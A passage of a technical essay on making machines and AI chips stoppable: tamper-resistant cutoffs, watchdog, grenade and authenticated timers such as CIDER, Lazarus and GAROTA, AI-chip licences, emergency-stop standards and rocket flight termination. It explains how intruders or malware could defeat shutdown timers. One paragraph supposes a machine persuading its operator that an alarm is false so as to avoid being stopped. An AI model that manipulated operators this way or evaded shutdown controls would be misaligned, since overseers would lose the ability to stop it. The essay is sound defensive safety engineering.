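These measures can keep software away from the mechanism, but a person with tools can still reach the wires. For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks accepted security modules that a visiting engineer could have compromised, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. A data centre operator can protect a power cutoff in the same way, but a drone may come down in a field where its owner cannot supervise it, so its cutoff must resist tampering on its own.

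Such a device needs sensors to detect tampering. Weingart's *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (1999) lists membranes that detect a breach of the enclosure, along with sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage. The device usually responds to tampering by erasing its secret keys, which is called *zeroisation*. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that protect such keys, is published by the standards institute NIST and defines four increasing levels of security. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a device at level 3 should erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering, and level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure.

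Makers of kill mechanisms would benefit from copying the named levels, but the standard was written to protect secrets, and erasing a secret does not necessarily stop a machine. If a drone needs a key to keep flying, erasing that key withdraws its permission to run. But if the device erases the key used to verify the operator's stop commands, an intruder can disable the kill mechanism by triggering the tamper response. Designers therefore have to decide which keys to erase and ensure that the machine cannot run once the mechanism can no longer stop it.

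Tegmark and Omohundro propose taking physical protection much further, with secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before a device acts. A drone would not fly without a proof that the flight was safe. Sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields would guard this hardware, and a precise rule would determine when to warn other devices and when to erase sensitive data. Fuses or other destructive parts could disable the hardware altogether, so that an intruder could not take it over.

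Tegmark and Omohundro warn that such parts risk becoming a "denial-of-service vector", a way to put the machine out of use. They also argue that destructive parts generally make physical attacks less rewarding. This is plausible for a thief who wants to use the drone, since he ends up with scrap. But these parts make it easier for an attacker who only wants to disable the drone, because he just has to trip a sensor. A lockout that an authorised person can reverse would do less damage than a blown fuse, but it would also give the intruder a reset procedure to attack.

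Accidents can trip the sensors too. Anderson and Kuhn report that one family of smartcard chips had a detector for abnormal operating conditions, but it raised so many false alarms during start-up that the cards' operating system no longer used it. Weingart advises designers of low-temperature sensors to allow for the cold a device may be exposed to in transit. If drones respond to a tripped sensor by blowing a fuse, cold weather in transit could destroy a whole shipment.

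Tegmark and Omohundro hope eventually for a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They list this as a research challenge and describe hardware that is provably safe "against specified levels of attack". They also concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device. This is tolerable for a kill mechanism if destroying it also stops the machine safely. Weingart more modestly advises repeating physical security evaluations periodically, because methods of attack keep developing. NIST scheduled approvals under the previous version of its standard to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026.

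### The missing premise

Suppose a kill mechanism meets all these requirements against a named adversary. The argument that people can stop the machine then looks simple:

1. The machine cannot alter, block or delay the mechanism.
2. Once triggered, the mechanism stops the machine.
3. Therefore, people can stop the machine.

Engineers can support the first premise with separate hardware and a small, verified design, and the second with tests. But together the premises show only that people have a working way to stop the machine. The people who live under the drone's patrol route care whether it will stop before it hurts them, which also depends on someone or something triggering the shutdown in time.

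"In time" means before the machine leaves the recoverable set, the states from which stopping it still prevents the harm. Suppose a fault will take a machine out of that set in 60 seconds. The alarm appears after 15 seconds, the operator needs 20 seconds to understand it, and a supervisor takes another 40 seconds to approve the shutdown. The command goes out after 75 seconds, 15 seconds too late, however well the relay is protected.

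People cannot respond to an emergency they don't know about, however good their controls are. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario is an example. Alam (2022), in *Cybersecurity*, attributes it to a race condition, a software bug that depends on the timing of events. The bug stalled the alarm system in a control room, so staff received no audible or visual alerts, and almost 55 million people were affected. A blackout of this size probably had other causes too, and no autonomous machine was resisting its operators.

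A trigger can also fire too early, causing harm even when the shutdown itself works. Alam recounts that false signals led the computer on NASA's Mars Polar Lander to shut off the engine too soon in December 1999, and the $165 million spacecraft crashed.

Independent instruments, automatic triggers and a shorter chain of approval all make a timely stop more likely. In the 60-second example, the operator would have sent the command after 35 seconds if the supervisor's approval had not been required. A dead-man trigger helps most when nobody notices a problem, but it loses much of its value if the operator renews permission out of habit or a program renews it without checking the machine's condition.

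Operators may also see the danger and still hesitate, because a shutdown is expensive or because they fear blame for a false alarm. A machine that can influence people could exploit this hesitation without touching the relay, by persuading the operator that the alarm was false or that stopping would do more harm than continuing. Both premises about the mechanism could still be true in that case. Whether a machine would have any motive to do this is a separate question.

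The trigger therefore needs protection against the same adversary as the rest of the mechanism. A cutoff that withstands hostile software is of little use if that software supplies the operator's only information about the drone.

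## Timers and resets that the machine's software cannot cancel

A dead-man trigger does not depend on what the machine's software reports. It needs a clock that the software cannot turn back and start-up code that the software cannot replace. Engineers met these requirements by gradually improving a part that many small computers already contain.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a counter that falls by one at every clock tick and resets the processor when it reaches zero. Software that is working properly keeps reloading the counter to prevent the reset. If the software hangs, the reloading stops and the device restarts. According to *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000), engineers developed the watchdog for uses such as industrial control, where electrical surges could flip bits of memory at random and lock up a machine indefinitely.

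A watchdog can fail to detect even an accidental fault. If the part of the patrol drone's software that reads messages hangs, but the part that flies the route keeps reloading the counter, the watchdog never fires.

Hostile software can defeat the watchdog because reloading the counter takes only an ordinary action, such as writing a fixed number to a certain address. If the counter runs out after ten seconds, malware can run indefinitely by reloading it every five seconds. An ordinary watchdog therefore protects only against software that fails by accident, the weakest adversary on the ladder.

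### The grenade timer

Stajano and Ross Anderson wanted cheap devices to be able to run other people's programs safely. One of their examples is a prepaid electricity meter that also runs a program from the customer's bank to top up the credit. If the bank's program got stuck in an endless loop, the meter could no longer cut off the power when the credit ran out. Larger processors have a protected mode that lets the operating system take back control, but many cheap ones had no such mode, so a guest program could do anything the operating system could, including reloading the watchdog timer.

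Their solution was a counter that nobody can reload once it is running, like a hand grenade after someone has pulled the pin. It works through a few signals:

1. The operating system chooses a number of clock ticks and raises the LOAD signal. The timer accepts the number only while it is not counting.
2. The operating system raises PULL PIN and hands control to the guest program. The countdown starts, and a line called IS FIZZING goes to 1. Until the countdown ends, the timer ignores both LOAD and PULL PIN.
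3. At zero, the BOOM output goes to 1 for one clock cycle. This output drives the processor's reset line, so the guest program dies and the operating system starts again.

Another input, FIRE, triggers the reset early, so a guest program can return control before its time is up. The guest can shorten its run but cannot lengthen it. If the operating system allows 20 million ticks on a 16 MHz processor, the guest has at most 1.25 seconds, whatever instructions it executes.

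The guest could use its 1.25 seconds to overwrite the operating system, so that the reset would start the guest's code instead. To prevent this, Stajano and Anderson have the timer hold the top bits of every memory address fixed during the countdown, which confines the guest to one region of memory. The code that runs first after a reset needs protection too. Stajano and Anderson admit that their way of passing control between the operating system and the guest is not particularly elegant.

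As a kill mechanism, the grenade timer has two other shortcomings. It stops healthy programs as well as hostile ones, which is fine for a guest program that needs a second but not for a drone on a three-hour patrol. The operating system that sets the countdown is also on the same device, so an intruder who controls that system can keep starting new countdowns, and a remote operator has no control over the timer.

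### A timer that only the operator can extend

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, describes CIDER, a system developed by Microsoft Research and several partners. CIDER lets the owner of a large fleet recover every device remotely, even if an intruder has taken full control of all of them.

The paper calls this power *dominance*. A server dominates a device if it can choose any program and force the device to run it within a fixed time. This goes further than attestation, which only gives the server evidence of what the device is running. For a network of traffic lights, the fixed time might be an hour, and the program might be repaired firmware or a simple routine that flashes the red lights.

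Dominance requires a reset that the firmware cannot prevent and a start-up check that decides what runs next. Without the check, the reset could restart the malware. The reset must be forced because malware can keep running without restarting the device, in which case the check might never run.

Latches protect the start-up check while untrusted firmware is running. They are open after a reset, so the start-up code can read the device's secret key and update its own files. Before starting the firmware, the start-up code closes one latch that blocks all access to the key and another that blocks changes to its own code. The firmware can open them only by resetting the device, which runs the start-up code again.

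This only works if the storage chip and the processor reset together, and on two of the team's three test boards they did not. On one, software could reset the storage chip separately, which would have opened the latch while the firmware was still running. The team added a lock that opens only with a secret number, which the firmware cannot read. On the other, the processor's reset never reached the storage chip, so the latch would have stayed closed permanently. The team soldered on a wire to connect the reset to the chip.

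In the simplest version of CIDER, the timer resets the device after a fixed period, and the start-up code requests permission from the server at each start. Xu and colleagues consider this secure but impractical, because each reset can interrupt important work and each start has to wait for the network. They solve both problems with signed messages called tickets.

The start-up code starts an authenticated watchdog timer with a period T and the server's public key. Nothing can cancel or restart the timer before the next reset, but a *deferral ticket* signed by the server can postpone that reset. To get a ticket, the firmware requests a fresh random number from the timer and sends it to the server with evidence of which software the device is running. If the server agrees, it signs a ticket containing the random number and the number of seconds to add. The firmware passes the ticket to the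 timer, which checks the random number and the signature before adding the seconds. These checks prevent the firmware from forging a ticket or reusing an old one.

A *boot ticket* lets the device start next time without contacting the server. At each start, the start-up code generates another random number, which the firmware can read but not change. The firmware obtains a signed ticket for this number and saves it for the next start. Because the number changes at every start, each boot ticket works only once.

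After a reset, the complete system goes through these steps:

1. The start-up code derives the device's working keys from its secret and closes the latch over the secret.
2. If a software update is waiting, the start-up code checks the server's signature, installs the update and resets the device.
3. Otherwise, it closes the latch over its own code and looks for a boot ticket. It checks the ticket's signature and random number, and checks that the firmware's fingerprint has not changed since the last start.
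4. If everything matches, it starts the timer and then the firmware.
5. If not, it starts the timer and then a small recovery program, which asks the server for a boot ticket or an update, saves the answer and resets the device.

The recovery program must process messages from the internet, so it is the part of CIDER most exposed to attack. The start-up code therefore trusts it no more than it trusts the firmware. An intruder who breaks into the recovery program keeps control only until the next reset. Because the program needs little time, that reset can come after seconds or minutes.

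### CIDER's assumptions and costs

Xu and colleagues assume a remote intruder who can take over the firmware completely but has no physical access to the device. They also assume that the hardware works as specified, that a critical part of CIDER's own code has no vulnerabilities, and that the server is secure. The intruder can block the network for a while but not indefinitely. CIDER therefore aims to withstand hostile software with full privileges, but not physical tampering. The assumption about the server is especially important because an intruder who controls the server controls the whole fleet.

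The team built CIDER on three boards costing about $240, $35 and $15. For the timer, they attached a separate microcontroller that costs less than $3 in volume, and they estimate that other parts could bring this below $1. It shares only two data wires and a reset wire with the main board. Its control program has 200 lines of code, plus a cryptographic library of 3,600 lines that others have formally verified. The team measured the following start-up times, in seconds:

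| Start-up | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| With a boot ticket | 1.25 | 1.73 | 4.35 |
| Without a boot ticket | 6.42 | 8.61 | 17.50 |
| With a small update to install | 15.60 | 20.80 | 30.20 |

The delay was longest on the cheapest board, whose slow processor took over four seconds to do the cryptography even with a ticket. Once the devices were running, renewing permission every minute, which the paper calls unreasonably frequent, slowed benchmark programs by only 0.28% to 0.64% on average. Renewing it every five minutes slowed them by at most 0.16%.

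These figures show that CIDER has low overhead, but the tests covered only speed and compatibility with ordinary software, and the longest ran for a day. The argument that CIDER is secure is based on its design and verified library rather than on attempts to break into it.

### Attacks that go around the timer

An intruder who cannot forge a ticket may still be able to stop the timer's clock or damage the device. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes Lazarus, a successor to CIDER that deals with such attacks. Lazarus also needs no separate timer board, because it runs the authenticated timer as software in a protected area of the main processor. On the small ARM chips used in the paper, the TrustZone-M feature divides the processor into a secure side and a normal side. Code on the normal side can use only what the start-up code has assigned to it.

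Lazarus relies on the chip's ordinary watchdog, which only the secure side can reload. Such watchdogs usually run for a few minutes at most, but the operator may want hours or weeks between tickets, so Lazarus uses a counter to extend the time. Shortly before it would reset the device, the watchdog sends a warning signal, and a routine on the secure side lowers the counter by one and reloads the watchdog unless the count has fallen below zero. With a one-minute watchdog and a counter set to ten, the device gets about ten minutes per ticket.

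On the chip in the prototype, the watchdog's clock stops in the deepest power-saving modes. Malware could put the device into such a mode to keep it out of the operator's reach. If a signal later woke the device, it might still have its old permission. Lazarus therefore makes the firmware request any change of power mode from the secure side, which blocks changes that would stop the clock. It also limits how often the firmware may write to flash memory, which wears out after too many writes. When the secure side detects misuse of these functions, it resets the device.

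Using less hardware makes the timer more dependent on the main processor. *SMARM+* (2026), which uses the same ARM feature to check devices for malware, notes that the normal and secure sides share one processor core and its interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task for a more urgent one. The normal side can therefore interrupt the secure side unless the secure side switches interrupts off. But a real-time operating system needs regular interrupts to keep time. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses this conflict. CIDER's separate board avoids it, so the extra $3 seems well spent for a dangerous machine.

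Lazarus can also replace most of its own recovery code with a signed update, and the server can verify that the device installed it. Such updates matter because protected code can have bugs too. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that search such code for vulnerabilities. It warns that a bug in a device's root of trust, the part that everything else relies on, can undermine every system built on it, and that some of these bugs can never be patched. Putting the start-up check in read-only memory stops intruders from changing it but also prevents repairs.

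### GAROTA and triggers other than the clock

CIDER and Lazarus act only when a timer runs out. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) lets a designer choose almost any event that can interrupt the processor, such as a sensor reading, a network message or an expired timer. When the event occurs, a protected routine runs, even if malware controls all the other software. GAROTA is designed for the smallest microcontrollers, which have a few kilobytes of memory and cost less than the hardware that CIDER or Lazarus needs.

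An interrupt normally makes the processor look up an address in a table and jump to the routine stored there. Malware could change the address, rewrite the routine, alter the settings that define the event, or turn interrupts off. GAROTA adds a small circuit that watches the processor's signals for these actions and resets the chip as soon as it detects one. Aliaj and colleagues call the resulting property *guaranteed triggering*. In the logic they use, it reads

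**G**(trigger → **F**(PC = start)).

**G** means "at all times", **F** means "at some later time", and PC is the address of the instruction the processor is executing. The formula means that whenever the trigger occurs, the processor will later reach the first instruction of the protected routine.

Malware might still interfere with the routine once it has begun, so the circuit checks that the routine starts at its first instruction and leaves only at its last, with no interruptions and no direct memory access by other hardware in between. Any violation resets the chip. After a reset, the protected routine runs from the beginning before any other application, with interrupts and direct memory access switched off, so the attack no longer works. This is called *re-triggering on failure*.

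The team first confirmed, using a program that examines every possible state of a circuit, that GAROTA's hardware modules satisfy simpler rules, such as "any outside attempt to change program memory causes a reset". They then used a theorem prover to confirm that these rules, together with a description of how the chip behaves, imply the two main properties. Checking the modules' 484 lines of hardware code took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer. In the prototype, the circuit increased the chip's logic elements by 2.3% and its registers by 4.8%.

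For the proof, the team assumed that the processor follows its specification. They did not verify the protected routine, which each user writes. If a routine meant to cut the power to a motor contains a bug, GAROTA guarantees only that the buggy routine will run. The proof also shows only that the routine will start eventually, not that it will start by a deadline. A designer who needs the motor to stop within 50 milliseconds has to establish that separately.

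One of the three sample applications sounds an alarm when a temperature sensor's reading passes a limit. Replacing the buzzer with a relay that cuts power to a motor would turn it into a kill mechanism, but when the sample routine finishes, it returns control to the ordinary software, which might switch the motor back on. The designer could prevent this with a routine that never returns, which GAROTA's second property allows, or with a relay that only a person can close again. In another sample, the chip resets when it receives a certain character over the network. This sample omits the signature check for simplicity, and the paper notes that real commands need one.

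*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) builds on GAROTA to catch intruders who misuse a program without changing its stored code, for example by making it jump past a security check. The hardware records every jump the program makes in memory that no software can alter, and a protected routine sends this record to the operator, who can then order a repair that the malware cannot block. The device can also be set to halt if the network stays blocked and the records never arrive, which gives ACFA a dead-man trigger that depends on what the program has done.

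Other work checks whether a device is clean after it restarts. CIDER's server accepts evidence signed with keys derived from the device's secret, so an intruder who has stolen the secret could make an infected device look healthy and keep collecting tickets. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a test that needs no secret. The test returns the device to a known state, gives it a randomised calculation and times it precisely, since active malware would slow the calculation down. A working prototype exists, but Aliaj and colleagues had earlier cautioned that such software-only methods rely on strong assumptions about exact timing and constant communication delays, which may not hold for devices in the field.

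### From recovery to deactivation

Researchers built CIDER and Lazarus to bring devices back into service. An operator can use the same parts in two ways to take a machine out of service.

The first is to stop issuing tickets. When the timer runs out, the start-up code finds no valid boot ticket, and the recovery program requests one from the server. The server normally replies with a ticket or an update, but the operator can have it send neither. The machine then alternates between start-up and recovery without running its application. This deactivates the machine by withdrawing permission, although some code still runs. An intruder who knows a flaw in the recovery program could take control for a few seconds or minutes in each round, so the operator should also block the attack at the network level or install a corrected version of the program.

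The second way is to authorise only a safe-mode program. For the patrol drone, this could be a short program that keeps the motors off and reports the drone's position and battery charge. The operator stays in contact with the drone and can find it if it has landed in a field. Xu and colleagues also use the term "safe mode", but for a program that keeps a device useful when it cannot reach the server. Their safe-mode lift keeps carrying passengers with its network connection off. If the fault were in the lift's doors, that program would keep the lift running despite the fault.

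Resetting the processor may also fail to stop the moving parts, because a separate motor controller could keep carrying out the last command it received. If the machine can safely lose power without warning, designers have to make the reset cut off the motors as well. If the machine needs time to finish, as a drone in flight does, the server can issue one last, short deferral ticket. The firmware can read the time remaining and, if it still works correctly, land the drone before the reset.

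The operator also has to decide to withhold the tickets, because a server that issues them automatically is limited by what attestation can detect. For example, malware that infects the running program without changing the stored copy can use the keys that the start-up code gave the program to keep collecting tickets.

### How long the machine can keep running

Suppose the operator decides at noon that a machine has to stop, and the server issues no more tickets. The timer has R hours left, and the machine already holds a valid boot ticket. It runs until the timer resets it after R hours. The start-up code finds the ticket, sees that the firmware is unchanged and starts it again with a new period of T hours. The machine cannot get another boot ticket, so the next reset is the last. Ignoring the seconds needed for the restart, the unwanted behaviour can last

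R + T.

The four hours left and the four-hour start-up period add up to eight hours. The machine may run until eight in the evening.

Only unchanged, approved software gets the second period. If an intruder has altered the stored firmware, the firmware's fingerprint no longer matches and the machine stops after R hours. If the malware exists only in working memory, the reset removes it, but the same vulnerable program restarts and the intruder may break in again.

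R can also be larger than it looks, because the firmware may hold a deferral ticket that it hasn't yet passed to the timer. If that ticket is worth four hours, the eight hours become twelve. Tickets that add time can also accumulate. A machine that starts with four hours and collects a four-hour ticket every hour gains three hours net each time, so after ten hours it has 34 hours left. The server therefore has to track how much time it has granted, unless each ticket resets the timer to a fixed maximum instead of adding to what is left. The ten-minute example from Lazarus works this way, with each valid ticket setting the counter back to ten minutes.

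Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a boot ticket lets firmware survive one more reset, and suggest shortening the timer period to compensate. With R and T both at one hour, the machine stops within two hours. The operator can also do without boot tickets, or issue them only just before a planned restart. This removes T from the sum and cuts the worst case from eight hours to four. On the HummingBoard, starting without a ticket takes only about five seconds longer, but the machine then needs a working network connection every time it starts.

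Even a bound of an hour or two helps only against slow harm. It may be enough for a camera that is sending junk traffic, but the vehicle 30 m from a wall will hit it in about two seconds. A fast machine needs a sensor trigger like GAROTA's, with the ticket timer as a backup for harm that no sensor detects.

### Network outages

The timer runs out whether the operator refuses to send a ticket or the network fails to deliver one. A shorter period therefore stops bad machines sooner, but it also stops healthy machines sooner in an outage.

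Suppose each ticket sets the timer back to its full period T, and healthy machines renew their tickets four times per period and hold a boot ticket. In the worst case for safety, the operator withdraws permission just after a renewal, and the machine runs for 2T. In the worst case for availability, the network fails just before a renewal, when the timer has already lost a quarter of its time:

| Period T | Longest run after the operator withdraws permission | Shortest outage that forces a healthy machine to restart | Shortest outage that stops it |
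|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 hours | 48 hours | 18 hours | 42 hours |

More frequent renewal brings the second and fourth columns closer together, and CIDER's measurements suggest that it adds almost no overhead to the device. But whatever the renewal period, a machine that has gone wrong can keep running for at least as long as the longest outage a healthy one can survive. If a water pump must work through a 24-hour outage, then a pump that has gone wrong can also run for 24 hours after its operator stops renewal, unless some other trigger stops it.

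An attacker who cannot break into any device might still cause an outage deliberately, by flooding the server with traffic until every timer in the fleet has run out. Xu and colleagues cite figures from the security company Symantec for the third quarter of 2015, when fewer than 1% of such attacks lasted longer than 24 hours. A fleet with a one-day timer period would have outlasted nearly all of them, but a fleet with a one-hour period could have lost all its machines at about the same time. The figures are over a decade old, so an operator should check current ones.

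The operator can ease the trade-off by giving machines a second route to the server, such as a satellite link, or by letting them run a limited local program during an outage. Timer periods can also differ within a fleet. An air-quality sensor that can do little harm might have a week, while a delivery vehicle might have ten minutes, with instructions to pull over before time runs out.

### Licences for AI chips

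Recent proposals apply the same idea to the processors that run AI systems in data centres. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that a dead-man trigger is the only workable kind for stolen or diverted chips, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. His design is meant to withstand owners with physical access to the chip, an adversary that CIDER leaves out.

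Petrie would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as some of the chip's addition or data routing, and holds a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the power comes on, rises when the block receives a valid signed licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become useless. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

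An intruder would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, and doing this by cutting into the chip would be extremely laborious. Having many blocks gives less protection against a weakness they share. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock all of them at once, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and mixing blocks of different designs. Nobody has built such a chip, and he expects new hardware would take years to design and longer to displace older chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also expects that chips with operating licences would need hardening during manufacture, and warns that mechanisms able to resist adversaries may be hard to design.

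This kind of allowance limits how much a chip computes rather than how long it runs. If a licence covers 24 hours at full speed, a chip running at half speed can continue for 48 hours, and one left idle with its power on keeps its allowance for later. The R + T bound therefore does not apply unless the chip also has a clock that its owner cannot stop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar licences. When one runs out, the chip would either shut down or continue at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity may be enough to enforce an export rule, but an AI agent would keep running, only more slowly.

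The trade-off with outages is the same as for cameras and drones. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a data centre has time to restore a broken connection or bring in new licences on a storage device. But an AI agent that the operator wanted to stop could also keep working for days. Cutting the power is much faster for chips in a data centre that the operator controls, so the licences serve as a safeguard for chips beyond the operator's reach.

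## Stopping without causing harm

Some machines are in a safe state once they are off. An operator who cuts the power to AI chips in a data centre usually loses only the work in progress. A lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, is nearly as easy to stop, because it can do no further harm once the spindle stops.

An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, so one in flight must land to reach it. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propulsion system* (2025) requires designers to ensure that a failure does not prevent continued safe flight and landing, or to minimise the hazard if they cannot. A kill mechanism that only cut the engine would cause the kind of failure that designers must guard against.

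When a lift loses power, its brake normally holds the car where it is. The passengers will not fall, but they may be stuck between floors, which is dangerous if the building is on fire. The lift's safe state is at a landing with the doors open, and it needs power to get there.

Even among medical devices, the risk of switching off varies. Switching off a radiotherapy machine ends the dose, but a patient on a ventilator can die within minutes if it is switched off. The risk of stopping an infusion pump depends on the drug, since a patient can usually go without a painkiller for an hour but perhaps not without a drug that maintains blood pressure. Designers therefore have to define the safe state for each machine and each use.

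### Commands and dead-man triggers

A command trigger can fail silently. If the aerial on a delivery vehicle's stop receiver breaks in March and the operator first needs it in June, the vehicle runs for three months without a working kill mechanism. Nobody notices, because a broken link looks the same as a working one until someone sends a command. With a dead-man trigger, the broken aerial would stop the vehicle as soon as its current permission ran out.

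However, as with CIDER's timer, an outage also stops healthy machines. Suppose the vehicle loses contact for more than ten seconds twice a day, mostly in tunnels, and needs an emergency stop once every five years. With a ten-second limit, it would make about 3,650 unnecessary stops for every necessary one, and a vehicle stopped in a tunnel is itself a hazard.

A command trigger avoids these stops, but if the link is down 1% of the time, about one emergency command in a hundred will not arrive. The true figure may be higher because the same event can cause both the emergency and the loss of contact, such as when a collision damages the aerial or an intruder jams the signal.

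Designers can make a vehicle brake immediately on a stop command but stop gradually when it loses contact with the operator. The operator's equipment sends a test message every second, and the stop receiver acknowledges it, so the operator soon learns of a broken link without the vehicle having to stop. If contact does not return, the vehicle slows down after ten seconds and pulls over after a minute.

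Neither a shutdown command nor an expired timer reveals a fault in the part that carries out the shutdown. If the contacts of a power relay have welded together, for example, the relay will not open in response to either.

### Emergency stops on machinery

The red mushroom-shaped button on factory machines is a command trigger, and engineers have agreed detailed rules for it. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

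| Category | How the machine stops | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | No |

The last column follows ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, explains that designers choose between categories 0 and 1 based on a risk assessment. The 2015 edition also limits the choice to these two categories.

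Braking a machine with its motor can stop it sooner than cutting the power immediately. If a lathe's heavy spindle coasts for 40 seconds without power but its motor can brake it in three, a category 1 stop is safer as long as the motor's controller works. A faulty controller may not brake the spindle at all, so a separate timer should cut the power after three seconds regardless. In the worst case, the spindle would then turn for about 43 seconds.

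A Category 2 stop suits a robot arm that has to hold a heavy part in place during a pause. It is unsuitable for an emergency because the motors still have power, so a software fault could set the arm moving again while someone is within reach.

An emergency stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, according to ISO (1996). A person who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to check its mode. The exception is equipment that releases trapped people. If a press has closed on someone's hand, a stop that locks the press shut prolongs the injury.

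The machine must also not restart by itself. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the 2015 edition keeps the stop in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The 2006 edition allowed a reset only where someone had triggered the stop. A person there is more likely to see whether anyone is still inside the machine. If an autonomous machine could restart by itself, its software might resume the task that made the stop necessary as soon as the power returned.

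The standard excludes machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, but the stop categories are still useful for thinking about the patrol drone. In the air, a category 0 stop makes the drone fall, and a category 2 stop leaves it hovering until its battery runs out. A category 1 stop lands the drone and then switches off its motors. This is the right stop, but it requires an onboard system that can still land the drone.

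### Autonomous machines under EU law

An emergency stop button also works only if someone is close enough to press it. Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, notes that the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires machines to have emergency stop devices. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive from 20 January 2027 and adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts and farm robots.

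Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor can use it to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. This requirement works like a dead-man's switch for supervision, although it cannot ensure that the supervisor is paying attention.

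The directive required a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it no longer received correct signals. The regulation instead requires that a communication failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which lets designers choose another response where stopping would be dangerous. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the risks call for it, but the manufacturer has to decide which attempts are foreseeable.

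### Flight termination

A rocket that has veered off course usually cannot land, so the people responsible for safety can only choose where and how it comes down. Its *flight termination system* ends the thrust, typically by bursting the propellant tanks or splitting the casing of a solid-fuel motor. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) assumes that termination will still result in some hazardous impacts, because no known system vaporises all the debris.

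The usual design has two *strings*, each with its own battery, command receiver, firing circuit and explosive charge, and either string can end the flight on its own. The receivers respond only to coded or encrypted commands, so that a stray or hostile transmission does not destroy a healthy rocket. Draft guidance in the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) describes redundancy and physical separation as common ways to keep one event from disabling the whole system. If the termination system shares parts with the rest of the rocket, the operator has to verify that no shared fault can disable both.

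The system also has to keep working during the accident it is meant to end. Under the draft circular, operators count the system's reliability as zero in their safety analysis if it could not function in the conditions where it may have to act. This matters especially for solid-fuel motors, which typically do not break up by themselves.

Designers can add parts that end the flight if the parts lose power, such as a relay whose default position triggers termination. The draft circular allows such parts but requires an analysis of unintended terminations, since the parts may make these more likely. Designers face the same choice between a command and a dead-man trigger, except that a false alarm here means losing the rocket.

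Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches a rocket's tracking data and sends the command to end the flight. In an autonomous flight safety system, a computer on the rocket compares its position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and issues the command itself. This computer needs the same protection from the rocket's other software as any other kill mechanism.

Making the decision onboard saves time. Suppose the tracking data is half a second old, the officer takes three seconds to decide, the radio link adds half a second, and the charges take half a second to act. A rocket moving at 1,500 m/s covers 6.75 km in those 4.5 seconds. Without the officer and the radio link, the delay is one second and the rocket covers 1.5 km. Engineers must set the limits at least this far inside the boundary they want to protect, so a faster system leaves the rocket more room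 to fly.

The FAA also considers sufficient numerical rules far more reliable than a person's decision that a flight has become erratic, which its guidance describes as "subject to significant judgment". However, an autonomous system has no officer who might notice something the rules leave out.

Uncrewed aircraft have gentler options. A small drone can stop its rotors and release a parachute, using a separate battery for both. But the parachute needs height to open. If it needs 30 metres and the drone patrols at 20, this method is little better than dropping the drone, and a controlled landing is safer while the flight controls still work. A larger aircraft can fly to an empty area its operator chose before take-off.

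### When continuing is safer

Ending a flight at the wrong moment can do more harm than letting it continue. If a rocket leaves its planned corridor when its debris would fall on an inhabited island, destroying it immediately could kill people who would be safe if it flew a few seconds longer. The FAA requires operators to set their limits so that the system takes the lower-risk option, even if that means delaying an abort until it would reduce the risk.

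It is better to decide before the rocket reaches the island, so operators set *conditional limits* ahead of populated areas. The rocket may cross one only if measurements such as its tank pressure, acceleration and orientation are within ranges fixed before launch. Otherwise, the system ends the flight while the debris can still fall into the sea. If the termination system might be needed later in the flight, operators must also end the flight before conditions such as vibration exceed what that system can withstand. Both rules make the system act while the rocket is still in its recoverable set.

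Since March 2026, all US launch licensing has come under a single set of rules called Part 450 (FAA, 2026). Operators may currently give up the ability to abort a flight only once they no longer need it for the rest of the flight. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the FAA proposed on November 9, 2026 to apply this test to each phase separately, so that operators could switch the capability off and later back on. The proposal is open for comment until December 9 and is not in force. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* presents it as a gain in flexibility that does not compromise safety standards.

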